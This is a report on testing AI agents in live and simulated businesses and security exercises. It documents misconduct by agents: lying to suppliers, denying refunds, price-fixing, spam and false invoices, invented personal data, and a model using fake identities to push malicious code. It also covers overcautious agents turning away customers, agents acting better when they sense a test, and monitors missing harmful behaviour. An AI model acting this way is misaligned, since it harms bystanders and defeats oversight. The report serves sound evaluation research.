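| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower average success rate than the older GPT-5.4, but there are nearly twice as many tasks that it completes every time. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds would do better with Astra, provided it first finds out which tasks Astra can't do. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 tasks every time, compared with 70 for Opus 4.6, while its average success rate only doubled. The Princeton study included neither Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may have begun to close the gap it found. The trend is uneven, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent than GPT-5.4.

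Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself, because the language model that plays the customer occasionally generates claims that the task does not support. An automatic check flagged 10.4 per cent of the customer's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7 per cent of those to Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed with the flags, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Failures were also hard to spot. In 81 per cent of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed a record and then ended the conversation normally. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark counted as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find.

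### Six failures that keep coming back

Agents forget what they have done or decided. This can happen when the record drops out of the context window and the agent doesn't search for it, as when Luna wrote a lateness policy and then failed to apply it. Andon Labs saw Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, lose track of earlier information in Vending-Bench 2. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, agents read the instructions early on but later overlooked details when no error message reminded them.

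Agents also act on events that never happened, such as the creation of a list of 93 contacts that o3 invented in the AI Village. A language model generates plausible text, so it may invent a missing fact. The invention then stays in the agent's history, where it looks like any other record. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the failure began with such an invention. Newer models seem to invent facts less often. GPT-5.2 did not invent resources in the Village as o3 had, though Gemini 4 Neon later made up birth dates for sign-up forms.

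Some agents get stuck in a loop because they change their actions without correcting the false belief behind them. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Endless loops have become rarer. The best models work steadily through a full year of Vending-Bench 2, and nearly all the agents in *ASIWorld* eventually recovered from mistakes that produced an error message, although many needed a lot of trial and error.

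Agents tend to trust anyone who sounds confident, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters showed with their forged board minutes. An agent receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's claims as text, and it often can't independently check who wrote them. Training to be helpful also makes it inclined to agree. ZenML's 2026 account still describes Andon Labs' agents as easy to manipulate, but it is unclear how models from late 2026 would do against determined reporters.

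Agents still often stop at their first attempt, as Epoch AI saw in the research tasks it gave to the models of November 2026. When a program crashes, an agent can tell that it needs to keep working, but it gets no such signal when a research idea is dull. Agents also tend to overrate their own work, so they see little reason to revise it.

Excessive caution is mostly a problem in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule strictly, and Fable 5.2 placed tiny orders because it suspected a trap. Training against rule-breaking probably contributes, and a model that recognises a test may mistake ordinary bad luck for part of it. The risk of excessive caution makes gullibility harder to fix, because an agent that becomes more suspicious of forged documents may also distrust honest suppliers.

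### Is the problem memory or judgement?

Wang and colleagues found that when agents failed, they usually still had the facts they needed, which limits how much a better memory would help. They had Claude read the 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents mostly answered research questions, and look for evidence that contradicted the eventual mistake. Claude found such evidence in 68 runs, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of these, a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still confirmed a list of nearby gyms.

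Most of these runs lasted a few dozen steps at most, so a full context window is unlikely to explain the failures. Wang and colleagues report checking only 11 of the runs by hand, so Claude may have misjudged some of the others. They also looked only at failures, and agents may ignore just as much evidence in runs that succeed.

Other evidence also suggests that agents fail because of poor judgement. Rahman and colleagues found that most failures begin with errors in reasoning or planning, and that invalid actions, the most common kind of mistake, usually result from those errors. In the original Vending-Bench, breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, which suggests that a full context window did not cause them.

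Limited memory still matters because an agent has to decide to look up anything it can't see, such as last week's order or its own staff handbook. It therefore needs to check things much more often, and poor judgement about when to check leads to failures.

Runs can also fail because the model provider's content filter stops the agent. This happened to the agent in charge in 26 of the 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues used. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

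### What have notes, larger windows and reviewers changed?

Notes work best when the harness shows them to the agent as it makes a decision, the way Claudius's improved inventory list showed costs. Agents that manage their own notes may never read them, or may distort them when shortening them. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each fact's source beside it, so that "not checked" can't become "verified" in a summary. They judged this the most direct remedy for 20 of the 95 failures, but have not tested it.

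A larger context window keeps more facts available, along with more mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and errors reduced accuracy further. Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in one turn without reasoning first, while its reasoning version, R1, did over 100 and GPT-5 did over 2,100. These results come from 2025 models doing simple sums, so they are weak evidence of how long today's models could run a shop.

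Agents that review other agents' work have helped less than one might expect, partly because they miss the same things, as Seymour Cash did. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best one found it in 26.8 per cent of programming runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, but only from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench.

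Choosing the best of several attempts makes use of a high pass@k, but it only works when a task can be repeated and the other attempts discarded. For example, a shop can't send a supplier eight versions of an order and keep the best one.

Another option is to save the agent's state regularly and return to an earlier state after a mistake. Wang and colleagues estimate that this alone would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failures. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. To help prevent such repeats, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the restored agent information from its failed attempt, and reports higher success rates on long engineering tasks. The method restores only the agent's history and an environment that the evaluator controls, so it can't undo outside actions such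 as sending an email or making a payment.

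## How do agents treat other people while pursuing a goal?

An agent that can email strangers and charge their cards can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. Profit figures and pass rates usually don't measure this harm. In Vending-Bench 2, money an agent gains by lying to a supplier counts the same as money it earns honestly, so evaluators have to read the agent's messages to tell the two apart.

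### Lies, refunds and cartels in the vending simulations

While trying to win Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", according to Andon Labs, quoted in the business magazine Inc. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". According to the website Claude World, the model's review of the year listed refund avoidance as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40 per cent price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", when it had ordered from competitors too.

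The lie to the supplier was worth much more than the unpaid refunds. In the invented June accounts, a 40 per cent discount on $900 of stock would save $360 and raise the month's gain from $482 to $842. Cheating customers out of refunds saved the model only a few hundred dollars over a whole year, a small amount compared with the average final balance of just over $8,000 that Futurism reports for Opus 4.6.

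Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview behaved similarly, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception or power-seeking by the model, though it still joined price cartels, less often than before. It also earned much less. Honesty was probably not the main reason, since its mistakes, such as paying scam suppliers, resembled those of far weaker models.

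The misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several vending machines compete, it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent.

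Claude Opus 5 also invented rival quotes. It broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price floors. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. TechFeed notes that, days before these results became public, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

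The 11 broken truces are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. Breaking an agreement to keep prices high also helps customers, although it cheats a rival. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* connects the broken truces with Opus 5's record profit of $11,182, but TechFeed makes clear that the model earned this when it played alone. In the Arena round of 24 July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Retail Systems reports that Sol also cheated its rivals, by persuading them to accept a minimum price and immediately undercutting them.

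All these agents had instructions that encouraged hard bargaining. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a prompt that stresses maximising profit and gives the agent full authority to act without asking a user. Retail Systems reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. According to TechFeed, those in the Arena also knew their competitors were AI agents.

### Invented details and unwanted messages

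Agents in live tests deal with real people. During MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one, calling it "a false statement about identity". An AI has no birth date, so the honest course is to pass the form to a person and wait.

Neon also promised customers things that it did not yet have. Many shops sell goods before they have them, but honest shops tell the customer. A customer who needs something within 24 hours has little time to buy it elsewhere if the shop doesn't deliver.

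Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make as much money as they could, and these agents did more harm. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked them. It then switched to Stripe, where it invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News and spammed them so heavily that one user complained in a public thread. Bottleneck Labs counted 2,797 spam emails in total. It voided every invoice immediately and disabled the email accounts.

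Agents can behave this way without a profit motive. In December 2025 the AI Village's agents, whose goal was to do "random acts of kindness", sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. One email thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously. According to the Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained. The agents then switched to asking for consent and built a prototype that let people opt in.

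The Village's staff changed the prompt to tell agents not to send unsolicited emails. They said mass emailing was a recent development and admitted that they should probably have made the change sooner. Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* compares this response to the technology industry's habit of causing harm first and apologising later. According to Gizmodo, Adam Binksmith, the director of Sage, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. His defence has some force, because the Village did reveal the problem. But the agents had already emailed more than 50 charities in October and received no replies, so the staff had some warning that strangers did not want these emails.

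The project at least made itself accountable by publishing its logs. Willison used them to reconstruct the steps that led to the email to Pike, which outsiders could not have done with most companies' agents.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The most serious known case comes from a test of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's public models were off. The models were not told to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of the task instructions also mistakenly prohibited the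 intended solution.

In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches, failed, and then wrongly concluded that a public software project was part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and, pretending to be human, wrote to the maintainers, who had nothing to do with the test. After an outside developer warned the maintainers about the code, the model used another false identity to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

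XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company had not seen this kind of manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Anthropic judged the overstepping somewhat less severe than in an earlier incident, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made those methods nearly certain to fail.

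### What did the replays show?

Anthropic and UK AISI both replayed the worst run without real internet access. In Anthropic's replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains why it rarely stopped.

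In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited its summary of past work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model still continued in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

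The two sets of replays are compatible if a warning works mainly before the agent has committed to a plan. The kind of warning may matter too, since Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning while UK AISI added facts to a summary. Either way, an evaluator can't rely on an agent to change course when it learns that somebody might get hurt.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person, it often answered correctly but still attacked when it resumed the task from the same point. Five other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. A developer who tests a model's conduct by asking it questions may therefore think it behaves much better than it does when carrying out a task.

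The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The only clearly invalid arguments Järviniemi and colleagues found were in favour of the maintainer being simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seemed to favour conclusions that would let it finish the task. They can't confirm the cause without more information about the model's training.

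They then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see whether the problem was limited to one run. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
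| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often if it had found the exercise easier, and OpenAI's later models do have higher rates. GPT-6 Astra's rate calls for some caution because in 89 per cent of its runs the model wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

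Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. The company suggests better training may have contributed, but UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports another Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model.

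### Does the instruction create the misconduct or reveal it?

A sceptic can argue that Vending-Bench encourages this behaviour, because the prompt stresses profit and the score counts only profit, which refunds reduce. People can bluff in games and still be honest in business, and an agent that knows its suppliers are software may see the task as a game. TechRepublic argues that in real companies, an agent with a hard business target and no good way to raise concerns may learn that ethical limits don't affect the outcome.

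But the same instructions produced different conduct in different models. Opus 4.7 lied in its runs, while Opus 4.8 did not. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This account comes from Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results but has an interest in the comparison as head of OpenAI. If this account is accurate, a model could follow the instruction to make money, treat people fairly and still win.

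The profit instruction therefore gives a model a motive, but how the model responds depends on its training. The AI Village and UK AISI cases support this view, because the agents in both gave too little weight to the people their goals affected, even though neither goal involved profit. An employer who tells a manager to maximise profit also expects the manager to obey the law without a reminder.

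Explicit rules probably still help. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, and Faisal mentions no spam or false invoices in that test. Bottleneck Labs' agents had no such limits in their prompt and sent many of both. Because the two tests used different models, a proper experiment would give the same models both sets of instructions. It should also check whether the rules still work late in a long run, because the warnings had little effect once Mythos 5 had begun its attack.

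Knowing that a test is simulated would excuse a model's conduct only if the model could reliably tell simulated people from real ones, and Mythos 5 could not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model recognises the simulation.

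### How evaluators protect bystanders

The simplest protection is a spending limit, but it protects the evaluator's money better than other people's. Qwen 3.8 had $300 to spend but billed strangers more than 40 times that. An evaluator also needs to limit how much an agent can charge and how many people it can contact. A low limit on contacts makes a live business test less realistic, since a human founder with no customers would normally contact potential ones.

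Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, as it did when Andon Labs' staff blocked the purchase of MacBooks for resale at $5. But spending one minute reviewing each of the 2,797 spam emails in Bottleneck Labs' test would have taken a person about 47 hours of a 72-hour run. Approval also makes the results harder to interpret, as it did for the early vending machines.

Automatic monitoring is faster but can miss things. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have immediately flagged the attack in UK AISI's test. Järviniemi and colleagues are less optimistic about monitors in general. They note that one Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

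Developers who search old records for problems find them late. An earlier search had missed the relevant records, so Anthropic didn't discover one of its four incidents until August 2026, about seven months after it happened. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

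UK AISI's security team discovered its own incident on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI has since searched about 40,000 past transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Until it has stronger controls, it will run these tests without internet access. This is the safest choice for bystanders, but a sealed test can't show what an agent would do with the real internet. Anthropic also paused some outside cyber evaluations, so for a time the incident reduced the amount of testing as well as its realism.

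An agent can also disclose that it is an AI, which Mythos 5 concealed from the maintainers. Disclosure helps people judge a message, but it also changes how they behave. Office workers tried to trick Andon Labs' vending agents, and curiosity about an AI manager brought early visitors to the café in Stockholm. Disclosure also doesn't help people who didn't want the message at all, because they have already received it. Asking people to opt in prevents unwanted messages, but then the agent is tested mostly on people who already like the idea.

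Workers need more than disclosure, because an agent may control their hours and income. At Andon Market, Andon Labs therefore employs the staff directly, guarantees their pay and had the final say on the dismissal. As a result, Luna never has to choose between paying the rent and paying the staff, which is one of the hardest decisions a failing shop's owner faces.

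## What can make a real-world result misleading?

The guaranteed wages at Andon Market are one of many ways live tests differ from ordinary work. Some of these differences make an agent look better than it is and others make it look worse, so a reader can't correct for them all by assuming every result is slightly too favorable.

### One run of one business

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that tests run only a few times cannot rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents. A single run can still show that something is possible. The researchers' example comes from CRUX, their project for running such tests regularly. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and several accounts, and asked it to publish a simple app in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote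 a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. It barely rules out a success rate of 5 per cent, because an agent with that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its first attempt. By the same standard, five successes in five attempts would rule out rates below about 55 per cent, and twenty in twenty would rule out rates below about 86 per cent. The CRUX run cost about $1,000, so twenty runs would cost about $20,000 and give Apple's reviewers 19 more unneeded apps to check.

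One failure is equally weak evidence that an agent can't do a job. Published results are probably skewed too, because a surprising success or a funny disaster makes a better story than a shop that did passably, and because the account often comes only from the people who ran the test.

Repeating a live test a year later doesn't solve the problem, because the internet will have changed. CRUX published its full logs so that others could check its conclusions, but a later agent with web access might find them and copy the solution. Petersson's forking method, in which researchers replay one moment of a live deployment many times, avoids this. It shows how much the agent's behaviour varies, but not how much the customers' behaviour would have varied.

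### Project Vend changed everything at once

Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases of Project Vend were not cleanly separated, because it kept changing the setup. Firmer instructions alone fixed some well-known problems, including Seymour Cash's all-night talk of transcendence and some of Claudius's unwise discounts. A reader who knows only that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 will credit the new model with improvements that came partly from the instructions, the new tools and customers who had stopped haggling.

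To separate two changes, an evaluator needs all four combinations. These weekly profits are invented:

| | Old tools | New tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | −$40 | $0 |
| New model | −$10 | $60 |

Changing both the model and the tools raises profit by $100 a week. The new model alone adds $30 and the new tools alone add $40. The other $30 appears only when the shop has both, perhaps because the old model rarely looks at the new inventory list. An evaluator who compared only the old model and tools with the new model and tools couldn't tell what caused the increase.

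Testing four combinations requires four similar shops, or four periods in one shop whose customers change over time. A dated record of changes is much cheaper. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance doesn't cover open-world tests, but this advice suits them even better, since nobody can rerun last month's trading. The record should also include which model was in use. News reports about the worker whom Luna dismissed name two different Claude models, and without dates an outsider can't tell which one failed to recall the handbook.

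### Customers who know it is an experiment

Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price and persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji. Pranks like these make an agent's business results worse than they would be with ordinary customers. Profits could rise once the staff grew tired of the pranks, even if the agent had not improved.

Curious customers, by contrast, can inflate early sales. Daily takings at Andon Café seem to have dropped by about two thirds between its first weeks and November, so anyone who judged the café by its opening month would have badly overestimated the business. MMM-Bench has the same weakness because it was held just before Christmas, although nobody knows whether the season helped or hurt its 15 businesses.

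Publicity is hard to avoid, but an evaluator can keep the business running through it and report the later months separately. Evaluators should also report separate figures for pranks. Anthropic partly did this when it gave the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters a machine to attack. Their success showed how easily someone could rob the agent, but not how much the machine would earn from ordinary customers.

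### Hidden help and missing costs

In phase two of Project Vend, people stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and resolved the agents' problems with customers. Anthropic says that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" but doesn't say how many hours people spent helping. If a vending machine makes $150 a week before labor costs and someone paid $25 an hour spends six hours a week helping the agents, the business makes nothing after paying that person.

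The CRUX researchers counted five occasions when they stepped in to help the agent. Apple's rules or a crash in the harness caused four of them, and the fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The researchers admit that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call.

Counting requests for help may also have changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one, and the researchers think the instruction may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app anyway, so the made-up number showed up only in the logs. But banning all help would mislead in a different way, because an agent stopped by a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, would get the same score as one that couldn't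 write an app.

The cost of the CRUX run depends on what one includes. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking for ten days whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Without prompting, the agent cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes. At $35 an hour, the ten days would have cost $8,400. The researchers also spent about eight hours preparing the test. Assuming their time costs $50 an hour, that adds $400 to the cost of one app, or $4 per app if the same preparation serves a hundred.

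Leaving out costs nearly always makes an agent's results look better than they are. MMM-Bench's published losses exclude the fees for running the models, and Andon Market's balance probably excludes some of its bills. A fair account would list what the agent spent, what the model cost to run and how long people worked, and would show one-off setup costs separately.

### How far do the harness and budget move a score?

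Few comparisons change only the harness, and the size of the effect varies a lot. Rahman and colleagues' method of choosing the best of several attempts cut failures by nearly half on Terminal-Bench but by only about a tenth on SWE-bench. No single correction would therefore convert a plain harness's score into a better harness's score. Part of the gain also comes from a bigger budget, because the rejected attempts have to be run too.

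Some harnesses hold an agent back. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 did slightly worse with a mouse and screen than with typed commands. The difference could easily be chance, but it fits a wider pattern. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reports that, across similar tests, the tasks agents can sustain are 10 to 100 times longer in text than on a screen. A live test that makes an agent click through websites may therefore measure its ability to use a screen more than its business sense. Extra capacity isn't always useful either. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context window.

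Whether every model should get the same harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always grade every model the same way, but lets instructions and settings vary with the purpose of the test. Identical conditions make sense for a buyer choosing between models. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should give it the setup in which it works best, since a poor setup would understate the danger. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the agent passes may end up with a setup that works only on that test.

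Results also depend on budget. Agents keep getting further on many real tasks as they spend more, so "failed with a budget of $50" is a more accurate finding than "failed". Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. Spending that much on every task would be too expensive for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so a low benchmark score may partly reflect a small budget.

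### Does the agent think it is in a test?

The CRUX researchers told their agent that it was in a test. They expected a capable model to work this out anyway. They also argued that such awareness is mainly a problem for tests of how an agent chooses to behave, because an agent that publishes an app has proved it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

That argument holds for successes but not for failures. Awareness of being tested can also hide an ability. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have earned less in Vending-Bench 2 partly because it was looking for traps. In tests of conduct, awareness is more likely to make a model look better than it is. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the newer Claude models' conduct had really improved since Mythos 5 or whether the models had noticed they were being tested.

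*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists evaluation awareness among three limits of testing only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, also points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. It wants outside assessors to work within AI companies, where they can examine what agents did on real jobs for staff.

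A live business, with real bank accounts and customers, also gives an agent fewer reasons to suspect a simulation, but the agent may still suspect one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote "in this simulation" while dealing with real people in the AI Village, and Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real programmer was part of an exercise. An agent with web access might also find news articles about its own shop. Evaluators can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, publish how often these occur and check whether the agent acted differently in those runs, but this would miss any suspicion the agent didn't write down.

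### Who pays for the test, and who can edit the report?

In Project Vend, Anthropic made the model, provided the premises and most of the customers, and wrote the reports. Its partner, Andon Labs, also has a stake in the results. Good results advertise its Pion platform, which it now offers to outsiders, and comic failures bring it attention. The company also sells to AI laboratories, and its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, describes its work as launching and scaling autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop".

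On its Y Combinator jobs page, Andon Labs called the machine in Anthropic's office "a huge hit". After the first month, Anthropic wrote that if it were entering the vending business, it would not hire Claudius. Both statements can be true, since a shop can be popular and lose money, but each gives a very different impression on its own.

Andon Labs designs the tests and decides which records to release, although it has published many unflattering results. All 15 businesses in MMM-Bench ran on Pion and lost money. The company says it opened Pion to get more real-world experiments, and independent groups could check its findings by repeating its tests there.

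AI developers' records of agents working for their own staff are another important source of evidence, but outsiders can see them only on the developers' terms. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

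Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on the company, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

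METR has partly addressed this concern by publishing several weaknesses that its staff found in Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and more in OpenAI's. It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it can afford to hire. But neither fact gives it a right to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a different concern from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

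A public report can mislead even if everything in it is true. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

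Assessors can limit this problem by describing what is missing. In its review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, marked each with a footnote and judged whether Anthropic had given the right reason for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it notes.

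OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project by a team of six, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its rules on publication.

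| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the developer can have removed | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
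| Another limit | METR can't reveal removed text when it comments on it | Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No published results on internal-only models |

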